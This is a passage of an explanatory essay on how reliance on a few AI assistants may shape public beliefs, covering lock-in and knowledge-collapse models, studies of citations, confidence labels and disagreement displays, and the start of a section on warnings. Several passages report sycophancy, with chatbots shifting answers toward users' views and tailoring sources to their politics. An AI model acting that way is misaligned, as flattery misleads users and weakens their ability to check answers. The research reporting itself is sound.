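Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

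Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the gap between the groups came from people who had first wanted AI and changed their minds after talking to a stranger, although the paper presents the gap mainly as evidence that contact with AI leads people to choose it again. The share who wanted AI fell by 16.7 points, from 62.2%, among those assigned to a person, and rose by only 2.4 points, from 67.7%, among those assigned to the chatbot. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after were worded a little differently.

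The participants had also expected the human listener to be judgemental, and found that person much less so. As with the students in Beijing, people who had a reason to try an unfamiliar source became more willing to use it. This effect might either reduce or increase dependence on an assistant, depending on which source people try. But the reaction was immediate and may not last, since the Fox viewers returned to their old habits.

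### Beliefs about the world

None of these AI studies tracked people's beliefs about the world. Rani and colleagues measured a skill, and the papers on the ChatGPT trial measured feelings and preferences. 404 Media describes a longer study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. This finding is a correlation and concerns loneliness, so it can't show whether relying on one assistant for a year changes the facts a person takes for granted.

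Researchers could investigate this with a design based on the two older field experiments. They would recruit people who already ask an assistant most of their questions and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would carry on as before, and another would get free and easy access to other sources, such as newspaper subscriptions and reference works. The third would get the same access and also a reason to use it, such as paid quizzes on what those sources contained. Nobody would have to use a deliberately slanted assistant. The researchers would ask participants about facts that the assistant's ordinary answers tend to leave out, once when the payments ended and again some months later.

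Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual level of significance, the researchers need about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group at the end. If the effect were as small as the one Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default summaries (*d* = 0.14), that would be about 800 people per group. With the drop-out of the ChatGPT trial, they would have to enrol about 2,100 per group to finish with 800. With the much lower drop-out of the Fox experiment, 840 would be enough. A month of heavy use might produce a larger effect than a single summary and so need fewer people. But if most of the effect faded before the final survey, as it did among the Fox viewers, even 800 per group would be too few to detect what remained.

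## What happens when many people rely on the same few systems?

A trial of that kind would compare individuals, so it would miss any effect of everyone around them using the same assistant. If the rest of the ethics committee had asked the same assistant about Kant, they would probably have shared the nurse's mistake, and nobody in the room could have corrected it.

### How many people ask, and what about

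*Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) collects recent figures on AI use. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly 70% more than the 700 million or so that ChatGPT had in July 2025. Google was reporting more than a billion monthly users of Gemini. In Pew surveys published in June, half of American adults had used a chatbot and about a quarter used one daily. The most common use was searching for information, at 42% of adults.

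These totals aren't market shares, because one company counts weekly users and the other counts monthly users, many people use both products, and someone who opens an app once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

Far fewer people say they use chatbots for news or political information. Only a small minority of Americans said they did in a 2025 survey cited in Zu (2026), *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*. Zu also examined what people typed in 4.30 million conversations between 2023 and 2025, and found that 3.9% involved political matters, broadly defined to include elections, taxes, courts and complaints to public agencies.

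Of the roughly 249,000 political messages, 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for processing a document, such as summarising or translating it. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. A user who asks what a court ruling means may have no view to weigh the answer against, so a slant in the answers every user receives could matter more for such requests than in an argument.

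The conversations came from three public collections, none of which is a random sample of AI users. About three quarters came from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their data when they used ChatGPT through a public site. LMSYS-Chat came from a site for comparing models, and ShareChat consists of conversations that people chose to publish. Political conversations made up 3.3% of those from WildChat, 3.9% of those from LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% of those from ShareChat. If the three collections had been the same size, the overall share would have been 8.6%.

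The language model that labelled the messages also classed too many as political. In a test set of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected 23% of its political labels. Zu therefore treats the percentages as a measure of broad contact with public affairs and warns against reading them as estimates for all users.

In WildChat, the political share was 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3% in North America. Zu suggests that people may turn to AI where other political information is scarce, costly or censored, although those who manage to access it there may also be unusually interested in politics. If the first explanation is right, some of the people who ask the most political questions also have the fewest other sources to check the answers against.

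### Two products may share one mistake

If users are split evenly between ChatGPT and Gemini, they are relying on two independent sources only if the assistants make different errors. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that different companies' models converge on one view of reality because their training is so similar. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* also says that the major chatbots' answers cluster around mainstream interpretations, partly because the chatbots rely on sources such as Wikipedia.

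Shared errors would be a better measure of concentration than user numbers. Suppose two assistants each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.25% of questions, and a user who compares them will nearly always see a disagreement when one is wrong. If they learned all their errors from the same texts, both will be wrong on the same 5%, and comparing them won't reveal any of those errors.

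An assistant may offer different links to different users, even though its training is the same for all of them. *AI Pandering* describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models posed as users with different politics, without stating their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to simulated users on different sides. Two people who use the same product could therefore end up with less in common than two people who use rival products.

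### The lock-in model

Lock-in is a state in which a population holds a belief so firmly that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that assistants could cause it by learning from the people they influence. Their mathematical model has one assistant and many users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. It works like this:

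1. Each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation and adds it to her earlier ones.
2. The assistant collects every user's overall belief and combines them.
3. It gives the combined belief to all the users.
4. Each user merges that belief with her own observations, as if it came from an independent source.
5. The assistant collects the merged beliefs, and the cycle continues.

The mistake is in the fourth step, where the user counts her own opinion twice because the assistant's answer already includes what she told it earlier. The assistant then makes a similar mistake when it treats her revised belief as new evidence, although part of that belief came from its own last answer. A whole population can become overconfident this way without any flattery, because people lose track of where their evidence came from. In a spiral between one user and a sycophantic assistant, by contrast,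 the user's confidence comes from replies chosen to please her.

Whether the loop gets out of control depends on three numbers. *N* is the number of participants including the assistant, so there are *N* − 1 users. λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. A weight of 1 means taking the other party's stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth of what they claim. Lock-in occurs when

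$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

When one user makes an observation, the assistant gives it weight λ₁ and passes it to the other *N* − 1 users, who each weight what they receive by λ₂. Added up over those users, the echo has (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ times the weight of the original, so the threshold of 1 is the point at which the two weigh the same. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, the ratio is 99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, just below the threshold. With a trust of 0.2, it is about 4.

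The table shows how much one observation counts in total, across all users' beliefs, as its echoes build up.

| Trips through the assistant | Product 0.5 | Product 1 | Product 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 6 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 11 | 1,398,101 |

With a product of 0.5, the echoes die away. Every old observation ends up with about the same weight, so the errors average out and people converge on the truth. With a product of exactly 1, people still converge on the truth but become overconfident. With a product of 4, the earliest observations far outweigh everything that comes later. People keep observing the world, but a new observation can hardly shift a belief that already seems to rest on a million others.

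Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability of converging on the true value is zero. The proof counts an estimate as false if it misses the truth by any amount, so a false estimate can still be close to the truth. With 100 users and a product of 4, about three quarters of the weight ends up on the first two rounds of observations. Those observations come from 100 people whose errors are unrelated, so the errors mostly cancel out. If the assistant makes no observations of its own, the group typically locks in to an estimate whose error is about 6% as large as that of a single observation by one person.

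The danger is much greater when the first users share a mistake. If the same textbooks taught most of them that Kant forbade every lie, averaging would not correct the mistake, and the loop would then make everyone certain of it.

### Simulated people and real prompts

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views. The researchers scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposing extremes at the two ends.

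On all four topics, opinions became more alike and settled near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In one case, the group's average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Pooling a balanced set of opinions wouldn't move the average that far, so the language model's biases, or the way it writes summaries, probably contributed. Every simulated person was the same model given different instructions, and real people are less alike.

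The simulation showed convergence but didn't test lock-in as defined above, because the simulated people never received new evidence that they could have resisted. Qiu and colleagues list such a test as future work.

For evidence from real people, they used an earlier release of WildChat, which has about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They had a language model extract the concepts in users' messages, arranged the concepts in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main measure covered concepts about morality, politics or religion.

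The researchers expected diversity to fall over time. On the main measure, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. The researchers also expected diversity to turn downwards whenever a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could study, but for one of them the other measures mostly gave no clear result. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users across version changes, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were significant, and the result on the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07).

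Even a clear drop would leave much of the hypothesis untested. A new version might change what people type because it handles some tasks better or refuses others, even if it had learned nothing from users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people ask about is also different from what they believe, since users who all ask about abortion could hold very different opinions on it.

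### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The model assumes that trust stays the same however many users there are, which makes lock-in seem certain for a large enough population. At a fixed trust of 0.1, for example, a billion users would give a product of 10 million. But an assistant that learns from a billion people can't sensibly give each of them a tenth of full weight. If it simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1 divided by the number of users, and the product would equal λ₂ however many there were. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the size of ChatGPT's audience alone doesn't show whether lock-in will happen.

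The number of assistants also matters. Suppose 100 users with a trust of 0.1 split evenly between two assistants, each of which learns only from its own users. Each loop then has a product of 0.5, which is below the threshold. At a trust of 0.2, each has a product of 2 and both lock in, though perhaps to different beliefs. If the beliefs differ, people could at least notice the disagreement. If the two assistants learn from each other's users through the same public web, they are closer to a single loop.

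The model's users never talk to each other. Adding conversation to the model makes things worse, because users would take their friends' views as independent evidence too. With 50 users and a trust of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 0.5. If each user also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of five friends' views, the group reaches the threshold. Conversation would help only if people remembered where their views came from and said so.

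The model also assumes that users observe the world for themselves but never check the assistant's answers. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that relaxes this assumption. It starts from Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Letting a population copy knowledge with little effort need not make it better off, because copying works only while others keep learning first-hand. Collins and colleagues added an AI system that follows the population's average, and the paradox remained. It disappeared when people could override the AI by learning for themselves after a copied answer had failed. This remedy requires people to notice the failure, and they may not, as when the nurse's claim about Kant went unchallenged in a committee meeting.

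The assistant in the model learns only from its users' beliefs. Real assistants also learn from books and scientific papers, and companies train them on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the answer. Qiu and colleagues say such independent sources of ability work against lock-in. These sources are weakest on questions like the one about Kant, where a computer can't check the answer.

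The loop can also run through the web without any training on users' conversations. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and builds an article around the list. An assistant that later searches the web may find the article and repeat the list as though someone else had compiled it. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it. Writers could already cause a similar loop by relying on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

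How quickly an assistant learns may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues analyse an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn across a wide range of conditions, but only if the system updates slowly enough. Several specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, improved learning in every setting the researchers considered, and replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one subject. These results are theoretical, but they give a reason to worry about reliance on a few general-purpose assistants, even if each is fairly accurate.

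### Knowledge collapse

Lock-in happens to people who keep gathering evidence but give too much weight to the old evidence. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) makes a separate argument that people will stop gathering evidence. He starts from the premise that language models tend to produce answers near the centre of their training data, so common views are well represented and rare ones drop out. The Decoder reports his example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". Economists take that explanation seriously, but a reader who stops there won't learn about the others they also take seriously.

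In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional ways of learning, which cover the full range of knowledge, and a cheaper AI-assisted way that covers mainly the centre of that range. When the AI-assisted way costs 20% less, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount. This figure comes from the model's default settings, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. People in the model can return to the traditional methods if they think rare knowledge is worth the cost, but they may not know what they are missing.

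Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on effort. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of one person's situation. For example, an investor needs to know how bonds work and how much risk she can bear. People often learn both kinds at once, and what they learn about bonds can benefit others.

Good advice could undermine this. Suppose it would take the nurse five hours to read up on Kant and lying, which would save her six hours of trouble with the committee's case. She does the reading, gains an hour overall, and writes notes that save 20 other nurses an hour each. Now suppose an assistant's free advice would save her four of the six hours. The reading would then save her only two more, so she skips it. She is three hours better off than before, but her colleagues lose the 20 hours her notes would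 have saved them. They might get much of that help from their own assistants, but those assistants would also have one less set of notes to learn from.

In the full model, general knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, because someone who understands the basics gets more out of studying her own case. A community with plenty of general knowledge therefore tends to maintain it, while one that has lost most of it may have little reason to rebuild it. As the AI's personal recommendations improve, a smaller loss of general knowledge is enough to push a community into decline. Beyond a certain accuracy, a community eventually loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with. This happens only if effort is sufficiently elastic, meaning that people study much less when studying benefits them less.

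If AI systems can generate some new knowledge themselves, the decline stops before reaching zero. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the rest of their argument still holds as long as such knowledge isn't a perfect substitute for human effort.

The model implies that an AI system can be too accurate for society's good, even though each person is better off using it today. The MIT Stone Center summarises the resulting policy as a moratorium on such systems while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. A government seems unlikely to order companies to give people worse medical advice so that they study harder. More practically, the model also implies that better ways of sharing and pooling what people learn always help.

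The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and critics have questioned its assumptions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured, and that the baseline model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. It also notes that earlier technologies have long raised similar alarms. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and people who study because they enjoy it. A few enthusiasts might preserve knowledge of a subject even if everyone else stopped studying it, though dull but important subjects may have too few of them.

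Some evidence suggests that public contributions have fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI. The critical paper puts the decline in knowledge sharing there at 25%. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study of Wikipedia that found less reading and writing of articles on subjects ChatGPT handles well. But posts may have fallen more than new knowledge has. The public lost little if most of the missing Stack Overflow questions had already been answered. If they were new problems, the solutions may now sit in private conversations where other programmers can't find them.

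### Could shared answers be good for people?

Many people who don't use AI assistants get their information from social media, where false and extreme claims can spread widely. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted power away from experts and that language models are shifting it back. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models a "technocratising force". Hvylya reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain them to the public.

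There are reasons to expect this effect. Kotran points out that AI companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers, whereas social media companies profit from whatever holds people's attention. Matthews adds that models often maintain their factual claims even to people who don't want to hear them. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments partly support this, since ordinary GPT-4o weakened false beliefs when told to argue against them.

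John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, concluded in March 2026 that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* says his article drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), language models played users, half of them with political opinions taken from survey data, and discussed politics with the leading chatbots. Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer.

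If that description is right, the formula makes people converge whenever the chatbot gives everyone the same answer. Suppose two users stand at 0 and 100 on some political scale, and the chatbot answers 55 to both. Each moves 20% of the way towards that answer, to 11 and 91, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 to 80. Any other shared answer would shrink it by the same amount. The simulation can therefore show where chatbots' answers lie and how much they vary, but not that real people move 20% of the way towards them. Rosen-Birch points out that the experiment cited in support of the 20% used chatbots instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants.

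He also objects that sycophantic chatbots tell people what they want to hear. If the chatbot answers 20 to the user at 30 and 80 to the user at 70, the same formula moves them to 28 and 72, widening the gap from 40 to 44. *AI Pandering* gives this objection some support. Its audit found that chatbots' answers moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. But that range measures how often answers moved, not how far, and after a small move the chatbot could still be more moderate than the user. If it would normally answer 55 but answers 65 to a user at 90, the formula still moves her down to 85.

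Moderate views can also be inaccurate, because the average view is sometimes wrong, and so are experts. Suppose 1,000 people each rely on their own mix of sources and each gets 10% of questions wrong, independently of the others. On a typical question, about 100 of them are mistaken, and the other 900 can correct them. Now suppose they all switch to one assistant that is wrong on 5% of questions, and never check its answers. The average number of mistaken people per question falls to 50, but everyone is now mistaken on the same questions, so all 1,000 people are wrong on one question in 20.

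The hopes of Williams and Burn-Murdoch are more compatible with the fears of Qiu and colleagues than they seem, because both groups expect people's beliefs to become more alike. They disagree about whether the shared beliefs will be true, and whether people will give up those that turn out to be false.

### What would settle it

Opinions should converge whether shared answers lock in existing beliefs or mostly spread good information, so measuring convergence wouldn't distinguish the two. Researchers would need questions on which the evidence has recently changed, such as a revised medical guideline. They could randomly assign people to ask an assistant or use other sources, then measure how quickly each group gave up the old advice. The assistant's users should change their minds more slowly if lock-in is under way, and faster if shared answers mostly spread good information. The researchers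 would also have to record what the assistant said, because an assistant that still gives the old advice may only be out of date.

Testing the loop itself would require help from an AI company. The company could train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned from recent users, then randomly assign people to use one or the other. If the version that learned from users repeats earlier versions' mistakes with more confidence, and its users adopt those mistakes, both halves of the loop are real. Qiu and colleagues say that AI companies are well placed to run such randomised studies, and that outsiders could run smaller ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

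The argument about moderation depends on how much an assistant's answers vary between users. Auditors could have people with opposing views ask the same factual questions, then record how far apart the answers are and which way they lean. They would also need to measure real users' opinions before and after some months of using the assistant, rather than rely on the assumed 20% figure.

Research on knowledge collapse still lacks an estimate of the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people's effort to learn responds to AI advice. An experimenter could give some hospitals or university courses an assistant that offers tailored advice and leave others without one. She would measure the quality of people's decisions, how much they studied, and how much they wrote down that others could use. If the groups with the assistant made better decisions and contributed just as much, that would cast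 doubt on the central assumption of Acemoglu and colleagues. If contributions fell, she would still need to find out whether the lost notes would have contained anything new.

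## Which design choices help or hinder checking other sources?

People can correct a mistake they share only if some of them check sources other than the assistant. The company that builds the assistant affects how likely they are to do this by deciding whether answers include links, how certain the answers sound, and what users have to do before seeing them.

These design choices can change how much people trust the assistant, how well they detect its errors, and how often they consult other sources. Studies often treat these outcomes as one, although *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws a similar distinction by sorting earlier research by whether it measured scepticism, verification or reliance. One outcome can change without the others. A warning might make the nurse trust her assistant less without making her doubt its claim about lying. She might catch a mistake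 without opening another source, because two sentences on the page contradict each other. Or she might check an encyclopedia and still miss the mistake because the encyclopedia repeats it.

### Linked citations

A link saves the user the trouble of finding a source. It also makes an answer look well researched, even if nobody opens it.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 Americans, using Google's AI-written answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links raised both just as much as valid ones. People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but the study didn't record whether anyone found an error by doing so. When the researchers analyzed the nine questions separately, the effect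 on trust was significant for only three.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ten questions of their own. ChatGPT's short replies came with no citation, one or five. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions, and they trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations. This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result for invalid links. One possible reason is that participants could see a web address by hovering over the citation, and an address about football under an answer about the moon is easy to spot, while an invented link can look relevant.

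In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked citations for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them, and they gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, but people may also have lost trust because of what they found, especially if the citation was random.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links help people avoid mistakes. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant named Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links.

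| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer | Minutes spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Agreement with wrong answers is high partly because the study used questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, links reduced agreement by 10 points if the answer stood alone, but by only 6 points if it came with an explanation, as assistants' answers usually do. Adding links to answers with explanations also made people take about 23 seconds longer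 per question.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Links without an explanation raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some of that increase was justified because more of them answered correctly, but about two thirds were still wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Participants who opened a link in these cases were still wrong 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opens a long page may not find the sentence that answers the question.

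Ordinary links can be less reliable than the ones in this experiment. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the EU before a national referendum. Expert reviewers objected to a cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Some fluent, relevant answers relied on these sources, so readers couldn't have spotted the problem from the answer's text.

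Showing the relevant passage beside the claim might make checking easier. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American users, who tended to prefer sources that opened within the chat and quoted the passage behind each claim. But the assistant would still choose the passage, and could leave out the next paragraph, where the author qualifies it.

A model's own explanation is a poor substitute for the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers about a document. People who got an explanation from a language model trusted the AI more, accepted more of its answers, and were worse at detecting errors than people who had only the document. A "TopK" display, which shows the few best-matching items, made people accept fewer answers. For complex answers such as summaries, people with either aid were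 somewhat less accurate than people with the document alone.

### Stated uncertainty

Nobody has time to check everything, so an assistant could help by indicating which answers are doubtful. In the earlier example of the nurse, a wrong belief wastes two hours of her time and a ten-minute check catches 60% of errors, so checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above about 14%. Suppose the assistant gives her 100 answers, of which 5 are wrong.

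| What she checks | Errors caught | Minutes spent | Minutes of trouble avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 answers | 3 | 1,000 | 360 | −640 |
| 20 marked as doubtful, including 4 wrong ones | 2.4 | 200 | 288 | +88 |
| 20 marked at random, including 1 wrong one | 0.6 | 200 | 72 | −128 |

Checking the claims that an AI system marks as doubtful is worthwhile if the marks are accurate, but wastes the user's time if they are random. Users also need to treat the marks as a reason to check, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

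In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers themselves. But Kim and colleagues note in their later paper that people rarely clicked on the source links. Perhaps the phrase led people to give more weight to what they already knew, which wouldn't help someone like the nurse, who knew nothing about the subject.

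Small differences in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A company would probably not expect changing "pretty" to "fairly" to affect users' behaviour. An assistant that sounds certain about everything encourages people to rely on its worst answers as much as its best.

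Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence label. Whether the answer was actually correct made a similarly small difference to the ratings.

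The researchers put both labels on right and wrong answers alike, so the experiment can't show how much a well-calibrated label would help. They also report that differences between the types of indicator disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, as one would expect, since participants no longer needed a hint. The small effect before that point is more relevant, because that is when a user would still be deciding what to do.

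People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how much of it came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. If the nurse sees "85%" and takes it to mean a 15% chance of error, a check is just worthwhile by her figures, but she won't make one if she thinks the assistant has already done it.

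Uncertainty signals can discourage checking. Li and Aral's participants clicked less and spent less time on answers when coloured highlighting showed how certain the AI was. The highlighting also lowered their trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain, which suggests that people don't always check what they distrust.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on the relations an answer asserts between things, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them detect errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, but didn't make them agree with the AI more. People in that group also said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They may have felt that the marks made their own checking unnecessary.

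### Showing disagreement

An assistant can show disagreement by listing rival answers with a source for each, or at least by mentioning that they exist.

Warren and colleagues tested something close to the simpler version. Some participants saw source icons and a sentence expressing doubt, such as a remark that not all the sources agreed about the drug dose. The effect on perceived accuracy was not clearly different from that of an ordinary low-confidence label. But participants saw only a general statement that sources disagreed, not what each source said, so they couldn't judge the dispute for themselves.

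People do react to contradictions they can see. Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is weak because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

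*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) produced better evidence by deliberately adding contradictions to answers. Its 604 participants agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones. The researchers put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often, so participants who rejected every contradictory answer would have rejected right ones too. In ordinary use, a contradiction is helpful only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Kim and colleagues found no contradictions in the right answers they collected, but they collected only 12.

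An assistant could also answer the same question several times and show where its answers differ. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the user has a reason to look elsewhere. Agreement would be weak evidence that they are right, because the same training produced both. Few people seem to make such comparisons unprompted. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, comparing several chatbots was one of the least common ways to verify an answer, while looking up more information online was the most common.

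Displaying disagreement makes answers longer and can mislead readers. If an assistant gives one eccentric author as much space as a field's consensus, readers may think experts are evenly divided. To prevent this, the assistant would have to indicate how much support each view has, and a reader who doesn't know the field would have to trust its assessment.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

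Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a suggestion. For example, a system can ask users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, make them wait for the AI's answer, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before the current generation of assistants existed. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing people the AI's suggestion and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

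Designs that rely on people thinking hard may also be less effective for the people most likely to overrely on AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites the same research for the finding that people with less "need for cognition", a taste for effortful thinking, are more likely to do so.

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer works best when they know something about the subject. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis first may notice when the AI contradicts it and ask why. A nurse who knows nothing about Kant could only guess if an assistant asked her whether he forbade every lie. If her guess matched the assistant's answer, she might become more confident without having any new evidence. The question might still help if it made her realise that she had no grounds for an opinion. The assistant could then suggest a source, but making her think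 doesn't by itself make her open it.

### Questions in place of conclusions

An assistant can also ask questions instead of giving a conclusion. It might ask the nurse whether her argument depends on Kant forbidding every lie, and where she could read what he wrote. Answering would take her longer than reading a summary, but it could lead her to Kant's own text.

The fact-checking chatbot that Jaidka and colleagues tested took a similar approach, and its benefit was small and didn't last. The chatbot always gave its verdict in the end, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people have to reach their own.

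Complete answers seem to make people less curious. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation or links, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time. The figure fell to 28.2% with an explanation, and to 12.7% with an explanation and links. People have fewer questions when an answer tells them more, so the drop isn't necessarily a problem. But when a wrong answer came with both, people still didn't want to ask a follow-up question about three quarters of the time.

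An assistant that asks questions can also lead its user. "Why did Kant forbid every lie?" assumes the disputed claim that he did, while "Do scholars agree about Kant and lying?" prompts the user to look into it. Someone who answers a series of slanted questions may feel that she reached the conclusion on her own, as people can when they write with a slanted assistant. Many users only want a simple fact, such as when a pharmacy closes, so an assistant that always answered with questions would soon annoy them.

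### Warnings and short lessons

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a brief warning that language models can sound confident, can follow instructions to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy. The second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 questions from a long-running election survey.

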